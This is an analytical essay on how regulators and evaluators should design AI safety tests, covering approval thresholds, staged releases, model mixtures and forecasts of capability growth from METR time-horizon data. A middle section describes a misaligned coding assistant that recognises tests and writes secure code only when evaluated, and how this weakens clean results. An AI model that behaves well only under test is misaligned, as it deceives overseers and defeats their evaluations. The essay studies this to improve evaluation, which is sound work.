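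Heart drugs have a median fixed cost of $141 million and median revenue of about $3.56 billion. Based on fixed costs alone, their critical threshold is 4%, close to the usual 5%. For a cancer drug with fixed costs of $650 million and revenue of $5 billion, the threshold is 13% before counting the cost of patients. If the model is right, a 5% standard would discourage some useful cancer drugs of this kind without preventing any misses.

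The fixed costs include developing the drug, so it matters when the standard is announced. An AI company that learns the standard before training a model can still avoid the training cost by dropping the project, so a fairly lenient test may be enough to deter it. After training, it can save only the cost of testing. Announcing the standard early therefore strengthens a test and costs little, although a company may not know before training how dangerous its model will be.

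A regulator could also misread its own records, which include good products that fail the test but not those that companies never submit. When it loosens the standard, companies with slightly better products start to apply, and many of those products fail. The failure rate among good applicants can then rise even though the regulator is losing fewer good products overall.

Hossain and colleagues play down the risk that a very profitable bad product will get through, because doctors and later monitoring would usually expose an ineffective drug before it earned that much. This is less reassuring for AI, because the skills that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, may be the ones customers pay for.

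### Repeated chances to pass

If a company pays once and gets ten chances at approval, the regulator has to cut the miss rate for each chance to about a tenth of *c*/*b*. This is the Bonferroni correction, justified by incentives. According to Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, the regulator doesn't need to correct at all if the company's costs rise in proportion to the number of tests.

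Companies may also stop testing when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to grant rewards in stages without making this profitable. Suppose the evidence is a running likelihood ratio in favour of safety, which starts at 1. If the system is dangerous, the chance that the ratio ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, however long the company keeps testing. A stage of release worth *r* that opens at level *a* is therefore worth at most *r*/*a* on average to a company with a dangerous system. The sum of these amounts across all stages must not exceed the entry cost.

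With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could allow a limited release worth $100 million once the evidence favors safety by 20 to 1, and a wider release worth another $1 billion at 200 to 1. A company with a dangerous system can expect at most $5 million from each stage, so it cannot expect a profit no matter when it stops testing.

### Requirements that incentives cannot enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can get every non-compliant AI provider to stay out of the market and every compliant one to enter. Each provider pays an entry fee, and its test results determine how much it may earn, up to a cap. For a pass-or-fail test, the highest acceptable miss rate is the fee divided by the cap. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can succeed only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is itself non-compliant.

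A checklist can easily violate this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and more than 80% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 70% of the biology requests and all the hacking requests, while model B refuses all the biology requests and 70% of the hacking requests, so both fail. A service that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 85% of each kind, so it passes. Its expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn, so any terms that make both A and B unprofitable also make the service unprofitable, along with any single model that has the same results as the service.

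The regulator must then either exclude some compliant providers or change the rule. It could set a limit on the average refusal rate, but A, B and the mixture all average 85%, so a strong hacking score could offset a weak one in biology. Since a miss in biology may be far worse than one in hacking, the regulator would probably do better to keep the separate limits and accept some false alarms.

Singh and colleagues also compared two image classifiers that identified birds, one of which relied too heavily on the background. The two produced almost the same evidence on easy pictures and differed mainly on hard ones, such as water birds on land. An evaluator on a small budget should test hard cases like these first.

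In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), moderate rules increase investment in safety, but overly strict ones may drive an AI provider out of the market.

### Paying for tests that find nothing

A test that deters developers from building dangerous systems may rarely find one. In the one-test example, the test is worth 0.605 units at a prior of 5%. If it also makes developers careful enough to cut the share of dangerous systems to 1%, its value rises to about 0.84. This figure counts the unit lost on each dangerous system that a developer would otherwise have built. The test would find four-fifths fewer dangers, however, so an evaluator who judged it by that number would think it had become less useful.

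*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds that developers' responses to testing can undermine the way governments pay private regulators. In the model, AI companies see how much a regulator has invested in detection before they decide how safe to be. If the government pays only when a regulator catches unsafe behaviour, a good regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, catches nobody and loses money. Regulators then stop investing in detection. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The government therefore needs enough of its own expertise to notice such failures.

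### Models that recognise a test

A model can respond to a test even if its developer is honest. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its developer did not intend. They begin with what they call a naïve safety case:

1. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.
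2. A misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, independently each time. An aligned one never would.
3. The developer runs 1,000 tests and all are clean, which has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, if the assistant is misaligned.
4. The odds of misalignment therefore fall from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 23,000.

The calculation holds only if the 1% rate is the same in tests as in real use. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it may write secure code in every test. In that case, a clean result is equally likely from an aligned or a misaligned system, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1 after any number of tests.

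An evaluator will usually be unsure whether this is happening. Let *s* be the probability that a misaligned system recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean tests is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.99^*n*,

which never falls below *s*. The next table shows the odds of misalignment after *n* clean tests, starting from even odds.

| Clean tests | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% |
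|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 2.3 |
| 300 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 17 | 1 to 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 23,000 | 1 to 99.6 | 1 to 10 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 |

With L = 100, the evaluator can deploy only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. If the prior odds are even and *s* is 1% or more, no number of these tests can bring the odds that low. If the prior probability of danger is only 5%, enough clean tests justify deployment as long as *s* is below about 19%.

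Nobody can look up *s*, and benchmarks of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) don't measure it directly, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. When Kovařík and colleagues reviewed the evidence in mid-2025, models' scores on these benchmarks were well above zero but not impressive. Some production models had correctly recognised that they were being evaluated, and in one case Claude 3.7 also recognised the purpose. Kovařík and colleagues expected this ability to improve steadily, and models have become much more capable since, so a low score from 2025 is weak evidence about a current model.

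### What to buy instead of more repetition

Suppose *s* is 10% and the evaluator has already run 300 clean tests. Another 700 clean tests would improve the odds from 1:6.9 to about 1:10, which is the limit however many more it runs. If the evaluator instead made the original 300 tests realistic enough to halve *s*, the odds would be 1:10.4, better than any number of extra tests could achieve.

A different kind of evidence can help even if it is fairly unreliable. Suppose a method that examines the model's internal computations misses 30% of misaligned systems and flags 10% of safe ones. If its errors are independent of the other tests' errors, a clean result would lower the odds of misalignment from 1:10 to 1:30. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced system might also make such methods less informative, though they think these methods may be harder to deceive than standard benchmarks.

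Repeating tests becomes useful again if the system cannot distinguish tests from use at all. The misaligned assistant must then write insecure code at the same rate in both, and Kovařík and colleagues calculate that the best rate for its objective is about 1 in 1,000 when there are 1,000 tests. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing and writes about 10 insecure pieces of code in 10,000 uses, compared with 100 in the naïve case. Doubling the number of tests leaves the chance of passing at 37% but halves the harm from a system that passes. Passing is still much weaker evidence that the system is aligned than the naïve calculation suggests.

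Making tests look like real use may not be enough, because the system might still recognise real use. Kovařík and colleagues show that extra tests can then be worthless. A developer can reduce this problem by restricting the system to tasks like those in the tests. The developer can also grade a random sample of the system's ordinary work without announcing which tasks will be checked. If 1% of that work is insecure, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one insecure example. Because the sample comes from actual use, there is no separate test to recognise. But some harm may already have happened by the time the work is graded, so this check is more suitable for a limited release and much less suitable for dangers where one failure could be catastrophic.

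These responses weaken the evidence from a clean result much more than the evidence from an alarm, because a model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability whether or not it recognised the test.

### Random inspections and worst-case rules

Unpredictable testing also helps against human attackers. Suppose an attacker can get past either of two safeguards, causing 100 units of harm through the first or 50 through the second, and the evaluator can afford to check and repair only one. If the attacker knows which one the evaluator will choose, the evaluator's best choice is the first, and the attacker causes 50 units of harm through the second. If the evaluator instead chooses at random, picking the first with a probability of two thirds, the expected harm falls by a third, to about 33 units, whichever safeguard the attacker tries. This works even if the attacker knows the probabilities,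 as long as the evaluator keeps the actual choice secret.

Random inspections can also deter companies from skipping safeguards, even if inspectors visit only a few. If skipping a safeguard saves a company $1 million and the fine is $20 million, inspecting slightly more than one company in twenty is enough, provided that inspectors always notice a missing safeguard. If they notice only half the time, they need to inspect about one in ten. If companies learn in advance whom the inspectors will visit, the rest can skip the safeguard without risking a fine. Tetenov notes that Manski has proposed randomising drug approval to deter unwanted applications.

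Worst-case criteria are easier to justify when developers or models respond to the test than when hazards arise by chance. In the two-hazard example, the split that minimised expected loss relied on a prior of 1% for hazard A. That prior no longer holds if an attacker can see the budget and choose between the hazards. The attacker would pick A and cause an expected loss of 4.76 units, while the minimax split limits the loss to 0.67 from either hazard. Accidental software faults do not become more common when an evaluator stops looking for them, so ignoring a good prior for them wastes money.

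But a worst-case rule can be less restrictive when the regulator knows what the other side wants. Tetenov points out that a regulator who uses the minimax rule against nature must reject every innovation, since any approval might be a mistake. Against companies that want a profit, the same regulator can approve products if the miss rate is below *c*/*b*, because companies with bad products then won't apply. The minimax split suits an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, but it is too pessimistic for a developer who only wants to release a product.

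### If most failures are not strategic

Most AI failures probably involve no attempt to pass a test. A model that gives wrong medical advice through ignorance will give it in tests too, so the naïve calculation is a reasonable start for such failures. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that when machines undermined tests in the past, the impulse to deceive mostly came from people. Volkswagen's engineers, for instance, programmed diesel cars to lower their emissions during official tests. As of mid-2025, Kovařík and colleagues knew of no significant harm from a test failure in which the deception came from the AI itself. The later break-in at Hugging Face harmed outsiders, but it happened during a test, so it is not a case of a system passing its tests and then behaving differently.

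Some researchers would set strategic behaviour aside until there is more evidence of it. Kovařík and colleagues reply that it might go undetected and that solutions will take time to develop. They also describe systems that got around a test without any apparent strategy. In one experiment, researchers tried to breed slow-replicating digital organisms by measuring their replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. Selection had favoured whichever organisms passed the tests, and something similar could happen when developers repeatedly adjust a model until it does well on the same tests.

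An evaluator can include this disagreement in the calculation by treating *s* as the share of dangerous systems that behave well only in tests, for whatever reason. If that share is 1% and the failure appears in 1% of runs, repeating the test is worthwhile up to about 460 clean results. Beyond that, any number of further tests can at most halve the odds of danger. If the share is 10%, that point comes at about 220 tests. For failures that appear in one run in a thousand, both figures are about ten times higher, so an evaluator looking for rare accidents should repeat tests for much longer before spending on more realistic ones.

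## Testing for present dangers or for later ones

In the earlier examples, the evaluator spent ten units on tests that already existed. But good tests can take months to build, and AI systems become more capable in the meantime. An evaluator therefore also has to divide its money between tests for dangers close to what current systems can do and tests for more severe dangers that may come later. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice mathematically.

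### How a crossing can go unnoticed

The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity, *y*, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. As AI improves, the most dangerous thing a system can do moves up the scale. The evaluator cannot see this true level, so its estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for dangers above the true level always find nothing, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

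The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the quality of testing at each level. If it is 2, for example, the tests covering a 0.01-wide stretch of the scale have about a 2% chance of detecting a system that has reached that stretch.

Suppose a regulator has set a danger threshold and a system's true level is above it. The evaluator misses the crossing only if every test between the threshold and the true level finds nothing. The probability of that follows in three steps:

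1. Divide the range between the threshold and the true level into narrow slices of width *w*. The tests in a slice at level *u* find nothing with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)*w*.
2. The model treats the slices as independent, so the probability that all of them find nothing is the product of these terms.
3. When *w* is very small, 1 − *r*(*u*)*w* is practically e^(−*r*(*u*)*w*). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is

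probability of a miss = e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the sensitivity accumulated between the threshold and the true level, or the area under *r*(*y*) over that range. Sensitivity below the threshold does not enter the formula.

Bova and colleagues compare a stronger and a weaker testing programme, with the threshold at level 5. Their results imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, which give the figures below. The last column shows how well each programme tracks a system that has just reached the threshold.

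| Testing | Crossing still missed at level 10 (stronger / weaker) | Average estimate when the true level is 5 (stronger / weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at all levels | under 0.01% / 8% | 4.5 / 3.2 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% / 41% | 4.5 / 3.2 |
| Sensitivity of 0.1 up to level 6, full above it | 0.03% / 12% | 1.1 / 1.1 |

With steady testing, even the weaker programme misses the threshold crossing just under 10% of the time. If its sensitivity collapses soon after the threshold, it misses the crossing about 40% of the time. When the threshold is well above level 6, where little testing remains, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

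The detection lag is the time between a crossing and its first detection. If danger rises by one level per time step, the average lag under steady testing is 0.5 steps for the stronger programme and 1.5 for the weaker one. When sensitivity collapses above level 6, the weaker programme's average lag falls to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only detected crossings and the programme now misses many that it would have detected late. An evaluator who judged programmes by average lag alone could therefore think a programme was quicker when it was missing more crossings.

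### Near the frontier or at the threshold

An evaluator could spend its whole budget on tests near the frontier, meaning the danger level of the most capable current systems. To place the next tests, it has to forecast the next system's level from its past estimates, which are usually too low. In the weaker programme, the average estimate for a system at level 5 is 3.2. If the evaluator builds tests up to one level above that estimate, they stop at 4.2, below the system's actual level. The next estimate is then also too low, and the gap grows. A sudden acceleration in danger makes this worse, because an evaluator that relies on the old trend notices it late.

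Spending everything at the threshold has a different drawback. In the table's last row, the evaluator barely tests below level 6 and estimates a level of 1.1 when the true level is 5. Starting the strong tests at level 5 would make misses rarer, but the estimate would still be about 1.1 until the crossing. Governments and developers would have had no time to prepare safeguards, and funders might already have cut the testing budget because nothing seemed to be happening. Harm could also occur below the threshold if the regulator set it too high or if several moderate abilities combined into a severe one. Threshold tests alone also cannot check whether evaluators will see precursor abilities before dangerous ones. Safety cases often assume they will, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes.

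Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They don't give a ratio, and they support this advice mainly by showing what goes wrong when an evaluator runs only one kind of test. They give more specific advice for some scenarios. If danger is rising slowly and steadily and is still far from any threshold, they would put money into new tests at or near the threshold, and register in advance which results would show that current estimates are too low. If earlier systems turned out to be more dangerous than they had seemed at release, and the threshold is now close, they suggest requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps, to gain time for testing.

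They also warn against starting late. An evaluator who delays has less time to build the same tests and, knowing less about the trend, has to guess where they belong. In one of their simulations, competition between developers reduces spending on new tests. Estimates stay accurate while the early tests are still hard enough, then fall far below the true level just past the threshold. Accurate estimates so far may therefore mean only that the first tests are still hard enough for current systems.

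### When an alarm can be false

The model has no false alarms and doesn't weigh the harm from either kind of error, so more sensitivity is always better in it. Bova and colleagues excluded false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable, and they acknowledge that real tests produce them. An estimate based on the highest level detected is especially vulnerable to false alarms, since one at a high level is enough to raise it.

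A small extension shows what could change. A safe system is at level 4 and a dangerous one at level 7, the threshold is 5, and the evaluator holds the system after any detection above the threshold. The prior is 5% and L is 100, as before. Tests above a system's true level now produce false detections at a tenth of the rate of real ones. If *S* is the total sensitivity between levels 5 and 7, the expected loss is

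0.05 × 100 × e^(−*S*) + 0.95 × (1 − e^(−0.1*S*)).

The expected loss is smallest, at 0.40, when *S* is about 4.4. The evaluator then misses 1.2% of dangerous systems and holds back 36% of safe ones. Raising *S* further would increase the expected loss even if the added sensitivity were free. With an L of 10, the best *S* is only about 1.8.

If the evaluator adds equally dense tests for levels 7 to 10, which no system has reached, the share of safe systems held rises from 36% to 67%, and the expected loss rises to 0.67. When false alarms cause large losses, an evaluator should still start building tests for severe dangers early, since building them takes time, but should not hold a system because of a single detection by one of these tests.

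Tests just below the threshold become more valuable because they help to check alarms. With the same density of tests between levels 4 and 5, a detection there is about 4.5 times as likely with the dangerous system as with the safe one, and finding nothing is about seven times as likely with the safe one. A severe alarm is therefore suspect if the tests find no sign of the easier abilities. False-alarm costs are a reason to spend more near the frontier than under the original model, while a higher L is a reason to increase sensitivity above the threshold.

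### Forecasting the lag

It is hard to work out the sensitivity of a real test from its published results, as Bova and colleagues concede. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, avoids the problem by simulating evaluations from real data. The data come from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study of time horizons, the 50%-success task lengths that it later estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other systems. The simulation works as follows:

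1. It predicts a success curve for the best AI systems every three months from 2025 to 2030. The time horizon doubles about every seven months. The steepness of the curve varied between real systems, so Bova used the average.
2. It predicts the cost of running each task. In the data, doubling the human time for a task typically doubled the cost of having an AI attempt it.
3. It defines a full evaluation as one with tasks covering the whole range from a 90% chance of success down to 10%.
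4. If the budget is too small for that, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first.
5. The simulated system attempts the remaining tasks, and the evaluator estimates whether it has crossed a threshold of 2^20 seconds. Bova calls this roughly two weeks, but it is 291 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work.

Because cost doubles each time task length doubles, the longest tasks take most of the money. An evaluator with half the full budget can still cover every doubling of task length except, at most, the last one, which runs from half the maximum length to the maximum.

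Bova compares two ways of turning results into an estimate. One fits METR's logistic success curve and reads off the time horizon. The other, which Bova considers closer to current practice, adds up the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight. The fitted curve detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score did well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late or, increasingly often, not at all.

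The weighted score fails because dropping hard tasks lowers the highest possible score. If three levels carry weights of 10, 15 and 20, a system that solves everything scores 45. Without the hardest level, the same system scores 25 and can never reach a threshold of 30. A fitted curve can extrapolate from the easier tasks. An evaluator short of money could therefore gain more from recording the difficulty of each task than from buying a few more hard ones.

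But the comparison favours the fitted curve, because the simulated systems follow the same kind of curve that the estimator fits. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how well such curves describe METR's real data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On 11 of 12 measures, giving all systems the same steepness predicted held-out results better than giving each system its own, which supports Bova's simplification. The curves also assume that longer tasks are more difficult for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes this was hardly the case. The assumption fitted better above 30 minutes, where the danger threshold lies, although none of METR's tasks at the time came close to 291 hours.

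### How quickly systems outgrow their tests

Capability has grown much faster than the simulation assumed. From the seven-month trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029, which would put 291 hours near the end of that year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update found that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 291 hours in about ten more months.

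Bova assumes that the cost of a full evaluation doubles whenever the time horizon does, so faster growth also makes that cost rise faster. The table shows what happens to an evaluator who can afford a full evaluation today and whose budget stays the same.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in the cost of a full evaluation | Share affordable after one year | Share affordable after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
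| 7 months | 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% |
| 3.6 months | 10 times a year | 10% | 1% |

Cheaper computing would lessen this. The pace could also change again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as one form of training took up more of developers' computing. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

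The cost assumption also covers only running the tests. Building them takes human time, because people have to attempt each task to establish how long it takes. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. Four attempts at a 291-hour task would take about 1,165 hours, or seven months of one person's work. Four people working in parallel would still need about seven weeks, during which the time horizon would grow by about 40% at the 2026 rate. More money cannot shorten that wait, so an evaluator who expects to need such tasks has to start early.

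METR's own tests can quickly stop being useful. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying an article in The Decoder, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the 2026 rate. Bova's simulation understates this kind of lag because suitable tasks always exist in it and only money is short.

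METR added Claude Mythos to its chart in May, and it remained the latest system there for about six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results, based partly on much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. At the 2026 rate, the time horizon would have more than tripled between the two updates. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that limited capacity may lead METR to measure some systems well after release and skip others entirely, whereas Bova's simulated evaluator tests every three months without fail. Old results also become less useful gradually. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that prediction errors grew almost steadily as evaluations aged from one month to 48. The largest errors grew most, which matters to an evaluator who fears a few serious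 misses more than many small mistakes.

Researchers know the growth rate of time horizons better than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, such an error would shift the date when models cross any given threshold by about four months. An evaluator with a high L should therefore set its trigger well below the threshold it considers dangerous.

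Crossing a threshold on these tests could still be a false alarm, because most of the tasks have answers computers can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. A rough logistic fit to those two figures gives a time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks.

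Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the famous forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between forecast and practice is widening. He is probably right that AI can do less than the forecasts suggest, but OpenAI's figures still show rapid growth. In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, which on the same rough fit means a time horizon of about 50 minutes and a doubling time of around five months. If the danger is that AI will automate AI research, an evaluator could use METR-style tasks as the early warning and run a smaller set of real research projects before ordering an expensive hold. Those projects also take time to prepare, so the evaluator should pay for them before the early warning arrives.
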